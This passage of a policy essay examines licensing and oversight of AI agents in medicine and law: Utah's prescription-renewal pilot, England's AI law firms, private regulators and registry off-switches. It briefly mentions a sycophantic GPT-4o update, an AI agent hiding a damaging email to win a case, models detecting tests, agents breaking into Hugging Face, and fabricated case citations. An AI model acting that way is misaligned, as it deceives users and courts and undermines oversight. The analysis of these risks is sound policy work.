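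A second group, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, proposed more detailed rules in *JAMA* in April 2026. An AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the USMLE. It would then work under supervision and receive a licence for a defined scope, renewable every year or two. Bergman told Penn LDI that in a rural clinic without doctors, such an AI might take histories and recommend next steps but leave prescribing to a clinician. Leading models passed that median some time ago, so nearly all the useful screening would happen in the supervised period.

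The two groups also differ over who should grant the licence. Bressman's group prefers a federal board but would leave discipline to state medical boards. Bergman's group wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, whose certificates would bind the states, and would discourage states from judging competence themselves. Fifty sets of examinations for the same software would be wasteful, but a single federal office that approved a faulty model would approve it for the whole country.

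The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would let an AI count as a practitioner under federal drug law if the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it and the state had authorised it to prescribe. The AI would need both a device approval and something like a licence, but the bill would create neither. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the session ends in early January 2027.

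### Renewing a prescription in Utah

Suppose the furniture shop owner lives in Utah and takes amlodipine for high blood pressure. Her tablets are running out and she has no refills left. On the website of Doctronic, an AI company, she can prove her identity and upload a photograph of the bottle. The AI compares the label with a national database of prescriptions. It then asks whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has noticed any side effects or changes in her health. If her answers are reassuring, it recommends another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes her to a doctor. It can't change her dose or start her on a new drug.

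The pilot began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions, by the count in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). They include contraceptives and treatments for diabetes and depression. Controlled substances such as opioids are excluded, and so are injections and short courses of antibiotics. Doctronic charges $4 a renewal, which it says covers identity checks and the retrieval of records, Medical Economics (2026) reports. (In its application, the company had promised that patients would pay nothing for the identity check.)

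Doctronic has no medical licence. In October 2025 it signed a contract with two state agencies, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce the rules against unlicensed practice for 12 months, as long as the company follows the agreed procedure. The state can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason, whereas a doctor facing revocation is entitled to a hearing. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

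The contract sets up a kind of residency in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first phase by requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of drugs.

Reviews on this scale will catch common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78 percent chance of finding none in the first 250 and a 29 percent chance of finding none in the first 1,250. If Doctronic then handled 100,000 renewals a year, it would make about 100 dangerous mistakes a year at that rate. Doctors make mistakes with renewals too, and nobody in Utah has measured how many, so even a known error rate for the AI would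 be hard to judge.

### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the percentages, which are shown below as approximate counts per 100 requests.

| What the AI recommended | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first doctor agreed | 66 |
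| Renew | The first doctor wanted more information, but a second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| Don't renew automatically | The doctor agreed | 19 |
| Don't renew automatically | The doctor thought the AI too cautious | 9 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91 percent of the AI's renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97 percent. The second figure is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, which could only raise the score. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent evaluation.

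The 91 percent is hard to interpret because doctors also disagree with one another. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among themselves. Still, 91 percent is lower than Doctronic's application might have led people to expect. The application cited the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. A rate of 91 percent would also have failed the test that Utah set for Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98 percent agreement in its first 250 cases and more than 99 percent in the next 1,000.

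About three months after the launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers found vulnerabilities when they tried to trick the system, but the office thought the pilot's limits made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It admitted that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Doctors were still approving every prescription at that stage, so the clean record mostly reflects their oversight. Doctronic remained in the first phase seven months after the partnership began.

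### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of it only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new side effect. It also argued that patients who keep renewing without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years. Doctors have a financial interest in keeping this work, but the board's medical argument doesn't depend on that interest.

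The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stressed that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that several clinicians had vetted the plan. That answers the objection only for the first phase, because the later phases are meant to let renewals go through without a doctor reviewing them first.

Two weeks later, the state gave a fuller answer in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A pharmacy database shows what the shop owner collected, but her doctor's records would also show her blood pressure and kidney tests. The office pointed out that busy clinics often approve renewals without checking such records closely, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or of the quantity last dispensed, without asking a doctor. It also conceded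 that full records matter most for long-term conditions, which are the ones Doctronic handles.

The office decided not to require the records, partly because about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It wanted Doctronic instead to urge patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and to note why any decline. The office proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners, for example, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The office also wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, taken off the list. Flecainide and the headache drug butalbital have since been removed.

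These changes suggest the board was right about part of the list. The memorandum states that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but it also calls for a blood test before long-term use of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It asked the company to drop both terms for renewals. Companies in Utah's pilots must now insure themselves or buy malpractice cover that includes AI, and Doctronic has such a policy.

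Each renewal also carries the name of a licensed doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* assures patients that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. But in the original contract, the licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. Such a doctor may never have seen the patient's case, though a patient who is harmed could still sue.

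Utah has meanwhile moved on to new prescriptions. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports Nolla Health's announcement on 5 October 2026 that the state had authorised it to issue AI-powered prescriptions. Its AI may diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe certain creams, and at first two doctors must independently approve each prescription. To advance, it needs at least 95 percent agreement and must never have missed a condition that is supposed to stop it, such as pregnancy. The second test is better because a few terrible decisions among hundreds of easy ones may barely lower an average.

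### What supervision achieves

American states have long experience of relaxing the supervision of nurse practitioners. Some states let them practise and prescribe independently, while others require a doctor's involvement. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier, Park and Wing, 2016) compared states as these rules changed and found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3 to 16 percent. It found no effect on infant deaths or malpractice insurance premiums.

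Those are blunt measures of quality, since a routine check-up rarely affects whether a baby survives. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, studied individual patients at 44 emergency departments run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, where chance partly determined whether a patient saw a doctor or a nurse practitioner. Patients of nurse practitioners stayed 11 percent longer and had 20 percent more preventable hospital admissions in the following month. But a randomly chosen nurse practitioner still did better than a randomly chosen doctor 38 percent of the time.

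The two studies are compatible. Supervision probably adds little to a child's check-up and more in an emergency department, where patients' problems are unfamiliar and sometimes complicated. Renewing a stable prescription seems closer to the check-up, which supports Utah's choice to start there. The overlap also matters, because states rarely measure nurse practitioners individually, and a single rule for all of them restricts the best unnecessarily while giving the worst too much freedom. Utah, by contrast, can relax supervision of one AI for one group of drugs based on that AI's own record.

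Supervision depends on the reviewers paying attention. A doctor who has approved 200 sensible prescription renewals in a row may barely read the AI agent's next recommendation, yet her approval would still be counted as agreement. The state could test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the doctors catch.

### Laws that keep AI out

Other states have set stricter limits. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from using titles or phrases that imply they hold a healthcare licence, or that a licensed person is providing the care. The law resembles certification in Friedman's sense because it protects the title but leaves the activity largely open, so a chatbot can still tell the shop owner what might be wrong with her back.

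An Illinois law signed in August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, for some supporting tasks, but the AI may not talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions independently. Each violation can carry a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so it may well not cover a general chatbot that people confide in.

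California's rule is easy to defend, because patients gain nothing from being misled about a licence. The Illinois ban is riskier. It protects people from bad AI therapy, but it would also deny them good AI therapy if someone developed it, and it gives developers no supervised way to show that their product is good. Utah's law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what they do with personal information. This allows the state to learn more about how the chatbots perform than a ban would, at some risk to the people who use them.

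### A licence for something that changes

A medical board can license a doctor once because she will practise in much the same way next month, but a model's behaviour may change in that time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the update had made the model far too eager to agree with users. That trait is dangerous if a patient wants to be told that she can stop taking her tablets. An annual test would probably have missed a fault that was introduced and removed within a week.

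A regulator could license each version separately, but developers would then put off useful repairs to avoid the paperwork. As a compromise, the FDA lets device manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. Software also allows a test that would be impossible with a doctor. Before releasing an update, Doctronic could run the new version on thousands of past renewals and have doctors examine every case where its decision differed from the old version's.

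Copies of an AI create a separate problem because they share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have 100 patients on a blood thinner, and one doctor in 100 doesn't know about a newly discovered drug interaction. Then 1,000 patients are in danger. Now suppose copies of one AI look after all 100,000 patients, and there is a 1 percent chance that the AI doesn't know about the interaction. The expected number in danger is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000. A second opinion from another copy would not help. Pharmacists might also be slower to notice the mistake, since it would appear on every prescription and look like normal practice.

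Shared software is quicker to correct than a group of doctors because one update can fix every copy. But until the update is ready, the regulator may have to suspend them all. In pilots like Nolla's, a severe injury to a patient stops the AI from acting alone and sends every case back to human reviewers, which works only if enough reviewers are available. If a service handled 1,000 prescriptions a day and each review took two minutes, it would need about 33 more hours of doctors' time every day, or four doctors reviewing full-time.

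## Licensing legal practice: professional monopoly and regulated firms

American lawyers, like doctors, normally need a degree, a licence and a pass in an exam. They must also pass a thorough character check, and they owe duties to the court as well as to their clients. The ban on unlicensed practice is also harder for software to avoid, because much of a lawyer's work is giving advice, and chatbots advise anyone who asks. England has dealt with this problem by licensing a law firm in which AI does most of the work.

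### Duties to the court

Before admitting a lawyer, bar examiners look into her criminal record, debts and any past dishonesty. Medical boards ask about some of this too, but it matters especially for lawyers because they hold clients' money and judges have to rely on what they say.

Suppose the furniture shop owner sues a hotel over a $7,000 invoice, and her lawyer finds an email in which she agreed to a discount. He may argue her case as strongly as the facts allow, but he can't tell the judge there was no discount, even if she asks him to. A lawyer who misleads a court can be fined or lose his licence. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and then defended them.

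An AI agent told to win the case might hide the email unless its developer had trained it not to. Developers could test for this more thoroughly than examiners can test a person, by running the agent through a thousand imaginary lawsuits, each with a damaging document to disclose. The main weakness is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Passing the bar examination would be even weaker evidence, for the same reasons as in medicine.

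### A ban that covers advice

In most states, applying the law to someone's particular situation counts as practising law, which requires a licence. This includes reading a shop owner's invoice and telling her that she still has time to sue, though a book may explain in general how to sue for a debt. People may represent themselves without a licence, but a company usually can't, except in some small claims courts. An AI-run company like those planned in Delaware would therefore need a human lawyer in most courts, however well its agent knew the law.

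The ban was not always so broad. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that an 1842 New Hampshire law let any citizen over 21 practise, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave the same right to every voter. But in 1841 the Illinois supreme court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, saying that the law protected people from the ignorance of "pretenders". Later in the century companies began to compete with lawyers for legal work outside the courtroom, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. So the ban has protected both clients and lawyers' incomes, and these two effects are hard to separate.

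### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

The best-known American case about an AI lawyer was about advertising claims, not the ban on unlicensed practice. DoNotPay, a subscription website, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the FTC accused it of never testing whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and never employing lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The final order, approved by the commissioners in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred the company from advertising that it performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* notes that the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

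The order concerns advertising, so DoNotPay can still draft a letter to a landlord. A small law firm had earlier sued DoNotPay in Illinois for practising law without a licence. A federal judge dismissed that case in 2023 because the firm couldn't show that DoNotPay had harmed it.

### An insurer sues over ChatGPT's advice

The insurer Nippon Life, a plaintiff with a clearer loss, is now making the same argument against OpenAI. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024. About a year later, her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen it. According to Nippon, she then gave ChatGPT her correspondence with the lawyer, asked whether she had been "gaslit", and dismissed the lawyer after it answered yes. With ChatGPT's help, she allegedly produced two lawsuits and more than 60 filings, at least one of which cited a case that didn't exist.

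Nippon sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026 (Pierga, *GPT, Esquire*, 2026). Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre to abuse the courts. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The case was still pending in October.

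Kalish thinks Nippon would have had an easy case against a friend who gave the same advice. ChatGPT is harder to fit into the law. OpenAI describes it as a helpful tool that improves access to justice, but also says it lacks the knowledge and intent needed to interfere with a contract. Nippon replies that OpenAI trained the tool and is responsible for it. Nippon also cites OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

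OpenAI's two claims are compatible, although Kalish accuses it of inconsistency, because a textbook can help people without intending anything. But a textbook doesn't read a client's letters and tell her that her lawyer is misleading her. The argument about intent mostly answers the claims about the settlement and the abuse of the courts. It is less relevant to the claim of unlicensed practice, since a person can practise law without a licence while intending only to be kind.

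Nippon also relies on the older Illinois law, written for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 law about corporations, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. The plaintiff is more unusual than the choice of statute. In 1841 the Illinois court wanted to protect the person who gets bad advice, but Nippon is that person's opponent. If Nippon wins, anyone who has to answer a lawsuit written with AI might try to recover the cost from the developer. There could be many such claims, since Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers.

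### New York's bill

New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) describes its aim as liability for chatbots "impersonating certain licensed professionals", but it would also apply to chatbots that impersonate nobody. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that the bill would bar a chatbot from giving a "substantive" answer that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Users could sue whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot for their losses. A notice that the chatbot isn't human would be compulsory, but it wouldn't be a defence. A developer that only licensed its model to another business would be exempt.

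The bill covers law and many other professions, so it is much broader than the Illinois ban on AI therapy. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. That line is already vague for human advisers, but they can ask a lawyer about a doubtful case. A chatbot's owner has to set a rule in advance for millions of conversations, so a cautious owner would block most legal questions.

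The bill reached a third reading in the state senate in March 2026. It went to the rules committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and will lapse at the end of the year unless both houses pass it.

### The firm holds the licence

English law has a narrower ban. It reserves only certain tasks, such as conducting a lawsuit for someone else, for authorised people and firms. Anyone may give general legal advice for money, though immigration advice has its own rules. A business therefore needs no licence to offer a chatbot that explains leases, but it does need one to use AI to run its customers' lawsuits.

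In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised its first purely AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. The Law Gazette reports that approval took eight months.

Garfield holds the authorisation as a firm, and its software has no licence of its own. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces and anything that goes wrong. The system needs the client's approval before it takes any step, such as sending a letter before a claim. It can't propose case law, because models are prone to inventing cases. According to Legal Era, the firm also tells customers that it won't advise them on the merits of a case. The SRA looked at how Garfield checks its work, protects confidential information and avoids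 acting for both sides of a dispute, and required closer supervision in the launch phase. Like every English law firm, Garfield must carry insurance, which for a company means cover of at least £3 million per claim.

Licensing the firm instead of the software avoids several problems. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether a thousand copies of the software count as one lawyer or a thousand. Garfield can replace its model without applying for a new licence, as long as the firm still meets the rules. A client who loses money because of a missed deadline can claim against an insured firm.

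The SRA's approach also holds individual professionals more strictly responsible than Utah's medical pilot, where the state promised not to discipline a doctor who only lends his name to a renewal. Garfield's solicitors remain responsible for work they may never have read. That gives them a strong reason to check the system, but the incentive works only while they have careers to lose and are few enough to notice what is happening. A firm could weaken it by hiring a solicitor near retirement to take the blame.

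### Garfield's first trial

In June 2026 Garfield won a trial for a freelance human resources consultant who was owed £7,000. The Pioneer's *AI-Powered law firm wins court case against human lawyers in UK first* (2026) reports that the system prepared the documents and witness statements, then instructed a human barrister, who argued the case for three hours at Wandsworth County Court. The judge also dismissed the other side's counterclaim.

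Garfield charged about £400. The price matters because the winner of an English small claim usually can't recover lawyers' fees from the loser. A solicitor who charged £250 an hour and spent 20 hours on the case would have cost the consultant £5,000 of her £7,000. But one victory is weak evidence of quality, since plenty of people with valid invoices win without any help. A better test would compare Garfield's clients with similar creditors who used a solicitor or had no help.

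Accounts differ on how much human lawyers did before the trial. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, writes that no lawyer oversaw that work. Two months earlier, however, Garfield's co-founder Philip Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a lawyer checks any document drafted by a language model before it goes out. He added that the lawyers so rarely change anything that having a human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit".

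He may be right, but rare changes don't prove it, because tired reviewers also change very little. Garfield could find out by asking a second lawyer to judge whether the changes improved the documents, without telling them who made each change. Cost is not a strong reason to stop checking. If a lawyer on £100 an hour spent 15 minutes on each case, the check would add £25 to a £400 bill.

The SRA went further in February 2026, when it authorised LawFairy, an immigration firm. LawFairy's system applies the visa rules step by step, as a flow chart would, and refers questions of judgement, such as whether an applicant is believable, to people. Sönke Lund, a lawyer whom Thomas interviewed, worries that such a system may not detect when a case falls under an exception that nobody encoded. He also doubts that complaints procedures are ready for cases in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement.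 Rose (2026) reported in November, in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, that LawFairy had completed its first case for a consumer, a Swiss citizen who wanted a UK visa. Conclusive Legal, which offers fixed-price litigation and calls itself "human first", opened two weeks later, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

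### Utah's legal sandbox

Utah tried something similar in August 2020, years before its medical pilot, when the state's supreme court opened a sandbox for legal services. Businesses in the sandbox could have owners who weren't lawyers, or let software and people without a licence give legal advice. The court's innovation office rated each applicant by risk and regularly collected data on three kinds of harm to clients: getting a bad legal result, failing to use a legal right, and buying a service they didn't need.

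In the sandbox's early years, the office reported fewer than one complaint of harm per thousand services. That is encouraging, but a tenant will not complain about a missed defence if she never learns that she had one. The usual argument for licensing lawyers is that clients cannot spot such mistakes, so complaints are a poor test of whether licensing is necessary. Having independent lawyers grade a random sample of files would be a much better one.

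In 2024 the court narrowed the sandbox to businesses that offered something new and would reach people in Utah who lacked legal help. Some participants had been fairly ordinary law firms that wanted outside investors. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2025), by researchers at Stanford Law School, counted 39 authorised businesses in 2022 and 11 in the spring of 2025. Judging by the complaint numbers, harm to clients probably wasn't the main reason for the retreat. A developer who spent two years building a service for the sandbox could have lost permission to offer it without having harmed clients.

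### What licences cost and what they buy

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), the economists Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others don't. Going from no licensing to full licensing in an occupation raised wages by about 15 percent and reduced employment by about 29 percent.

They then estimated that licensing destroyed about 12 percent of an occupation's surplus, meaning the benefit that workers and customers get from the occupation beyond what it costs them. In an occupation with a surplus of $100 million a year, workers would lose about $8.4 million and customers $3.6 million. Workers lose more because their higher wages make up for only about 60 percent of the cost of the required training. Customers pay higher prices but also value the licensed service more, which offsets about 80 percent of the increase.

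These figures can't simply be applied to lawyers, because every state licenses them, leaving no unlicensed state for comparison. The case for licensing may also be stronger in law than in the average occupation, because clients find the quality of legal work so hard to judge.

Suppose a careful review of a shop lease costs a lawyer $300 to provide and is worth $400 to the client, while a careless one costs $50 and is worth $100. If clients can't tell them apart and half the reviews are careful, a review is worth $250 on average, and nobody will pay more than that. Careful lawyers can't work for $250, so they leave, and only careless reviews remain. If a licence excludes careless lawyers, clients will pay up to $400 for a review, so careful lawyers can cover their costs.

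But it also means that a client who has only $100 gets no legal help. The economist Hayne Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that minimum standards can help when buyers can't judge quality, but that a profession allowed to set its own standard will tend to set it too high.

Some of the costs that Kleiner and Soltas measured would be much smaller for AI. Each new lawyer has to spend three years at law school, but a developer would pay for an examination once and could then run as many copies of the agent as it liked. The danger Leland described would remain, because lawyers could require one of their own to sign every document an AI agent drafts, turning a service that costs a few cents into one that costs hundreds of dollars. Large AI companies might also welcome a $5 million entry test, because it would keep out new competitors that couldn't afford it.

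### People who have no lawyer

The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that poorer Americans get no legal help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. If they could not use an AI agent, they would usually have no adviser.

In an invented example, 100 tenants face eviction and ten of them have a lawyer. Sixty percent of tenants with a lawyer would keep their homes, compared with 40 percent of those with an AI agent and 20 percent of those on their own.

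| | With a lawyer | With an AI agent | Alone | Homes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice banned | 10 | 0 | 90 | 24 |
| AI advice allowed | 10 | 90 | 0 | 42 |
| AI advice allowed, and half the lawyers' clients switch to it | 5 | 95 | 0 | 41 |
| AI advice allowed, but only 10 percent of its users keep their homes | 10 | 90 | 0 | 15 |

An AI agent that is clearly worse than a lawyer can still do a great deal of good, even if some people use it instead of getting better help. It does harm if it leaves people worse off than they would be with no help, for instance by persuading tenants to ignore a reasonable settlement. An entry test that required agents to be as good as lawyers would therefore exclude some useful ones. For people without lawyers, the test should be whether they do better with the agent than alone.

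Both outcomes happen. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who beat the energy company SSE in a dispute over a broken electricity meter. Dela Torre, if Nippon's account is right, gave up sound advice and made 60 hopeless filings. Her opponent and the court also had to spend time on them, which my table leaves out because it counts only tenants' homes.

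### Regulators that compete

Few governments have the staff to run these tests. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators to do the work. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry bodies have more of that skill but no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

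Under their plan, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which may be businesses or charities, develop ways to achieve it and apply for a licence. Every company in the field must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on price and convenience, but they aren't supposed to compete by being more lenient, because each must meet the government's target to keep its licence.

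For legal agents, a state might require that no more than one case in 1,000 involve a serious error, such as a missed deadline. One regulator might test agents with actors playing clients, another might have lawyers grade a sample of real files, and a third might run software that checks every document before it is sent. Garfield could choose whichever regulator suited it. Regulators could also work in several countries, each with its own targets, which would be useful because the law on debts and leases differs between countries.

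### Choosing the laxest examiner

A developer with a poor agent would look for the regulator most likely to pass it. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and cite two cautionary examples from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise the company properly.

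The main safeguard is that the government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences. It would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and rivals would have a reason to report a regulator that cheated. But the threat of revocation has to be credible. If a regulator could earn an extra $1 million a year by being lax, and its licence was worth $10 million, it would lose by cheating only if the chance of revocation was above 10 percent a year.

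Auditors need large samples to detect a lax regulator, because small ones can miss rare mistakes, as with Utah's prescription reviews. If the limit were one serious error per 1,000 cases and the agents that one regulator approved made three, auditors who checked 5,000 cases would expect to find about 15 errors instead of five, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

Letting firms choose who checks them may be the bigger problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors were paid from a central fund, and a sample of their readings was rechecked. They were 80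 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less.

Random assignment would remove the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, because a regulator with a cheaper method couldn't use it to win customers. A state could combine random assignment with some competition by letting developers choose their day-to-day regulator and having a second regulator, drawn at random and paid from a common fund, recheck a sample of the first regulator's cases.

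Hadfield and Clark concede that competition between regulators would fail in a field with only two or three companies, because a regulator that lost one of them as a customer might have to close. Many firms may sell legal agents, but most will probably build them on a handful of models, so a regulator that refused to approve one of those models would reject a large share of its own customers at once.

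## Checks by banks and platforms, revocation, and agents that never register

After a regulator withdraws its approval of a sales agent, the software still runs, and its owner can keep taking orders until the people it deals with turn it away. Hadfield would make them check an agent's registration by penalising businesses that deal with unregistered agents. Revoking a registration would then, Hadfield argues, work as an "off-switch" that quickly removes most of the agent's economic value.

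How well these checks work depends on how many banks and platforms actually carry them out, and on whether an excluded agent can earn enough to keep operating by using only those that don't.

### The 2023 plan for frontier models

The idea of a registry began with AI models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) proposed that governments register frontier models, the most advanced ones. It set the threshold slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large each model was, how they had trained it and what they knew about its abilities. They wouldn't have to hand over the model or pass a test, but a developer that lied could lose its registration.

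Under the proposal, it would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to use one, and the ban on use would cover individuals as well as companies and public bodies. *AI Model Registries* (2024) developed the proposal further. By 2026 Hadfield wrote about penalties for commercial buyers only, which is more realistic because few people know which model answers their questions on a shop's website.

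In Hadfield's example of when to use the off-switch, one developer tells the registry that its new model has a dangerous ability. The registry realises that a rival's model may have the same ability, which the rival never tested for. The registry could suspend the rival's model until the tests were done. For the suspension to take effect quickly, buyers' software might have to confirm a model's registration every time it sent the model a request.

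The 2023 proposal concedes that most people who comply will mean no harm, but argues that the police can then see who has chosen not to register and look at them more closely. This argument is good for frontier models, because only a few companies can afford to train one and an unregistered company would stand out. It is much weaker for AI agents. If a million hobbyists and small businesses hadn't got round to registering, and a thousand swindlers were hiding among them, the police would learn almost nothing from a missing registration.

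### Revoking a registration, step by step

Suppose a trader has registered his sales agent, and forty customers complain to the registry that they each paid a $400 deposit for a table that never arrived. An official must decide, on incomplete evidence, whether this is fraud or a late delivery. American medical boards face similar uncertainty, and they suspend a doctor at once if patients seem to be in danger, then hold the hearing afterwards. The registry could likewise suspend the agent on strong evidence and revoke its registration only after hearing from the trader.

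A dishonest trader who got a week's warning would use it to empty his bank account, so the registry would have to change the agent's status and get a court to freeze the money before notifying him.

The suspension has no effect until somebody checks the register. If the agent takes ten deposits an hour and the payment company checks once a day, the trader could collect up to $96,000 more after the suspension. With hourly checks, he could collect at most $4,000.

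Web browsers have had trouble with the same kind of check. A website uses a certificate to prove that it is genuine. For years, many browsers asked the issuer whether a certificate was still valid but accepted it if no answer came, so an attacker could use a revoked certificate by blocking the answer. The queries also showed the issuer which sites people were visiting. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer, closed its query service in August 2025 and now publishes lists of revoked certificates. It also offers certificates that expire after about six days. An agent's credential could expire every hour unless the registry renewed it. A suspended agent's credential would then stop working within an hour, and the registry wouldn't see each transaction because nobody would need to query it.

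Revocation can also leave orders unfinished. If every payment stops at once, the trader can't refund the forty customers or pay the carpenter who has already made some of the tables. When England's Solicitors Regulation Authority closes a law firm, it appoints another solicitor to take charge of the files and the clients' money. A registry could do something similar, or give the agent a status that allows deliveries and refunds but no new orders.

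Finally, the trader may be innocent. If a flood held up his timber, each day of suspension costs him sales he'll never recover, so he should get a hearing within days and be able to appeal to a court. Compensation for bad mistakes would make officials more careful, though it might also make them reluctant to suspend a large company's agent.

| | Suspended doctor | British company struck off the register | AI agent with a revoked registration |
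|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate if patients are in danger | Usually about two months after a public notice | As fast as counterparties check |
| Who enforces it | Hospitals, pharmacies and insurers | Mainly the company's bank | Any business whose software checks |
| Unfinished business | Colleagues take over the patients | Remaining property passes to the Crown | Needs a new rule |
| Coming back | Difficult under another name | The owners can form another company | A new copy within seconds, unless the ban covers the principal |
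| Penalty for carrying on | Prosecution of the doctor | Possible personal liability for whoever carries on the business | Must fall on the principal |

Company registration is a poor model for protecting customers, who may have to ask a court to restore a dissolved company before they can sue it. Medical licensing is a better model, mostly because the institutions that deal with doctors have good reasons of their own to check their licences.

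### What banks know about their customers

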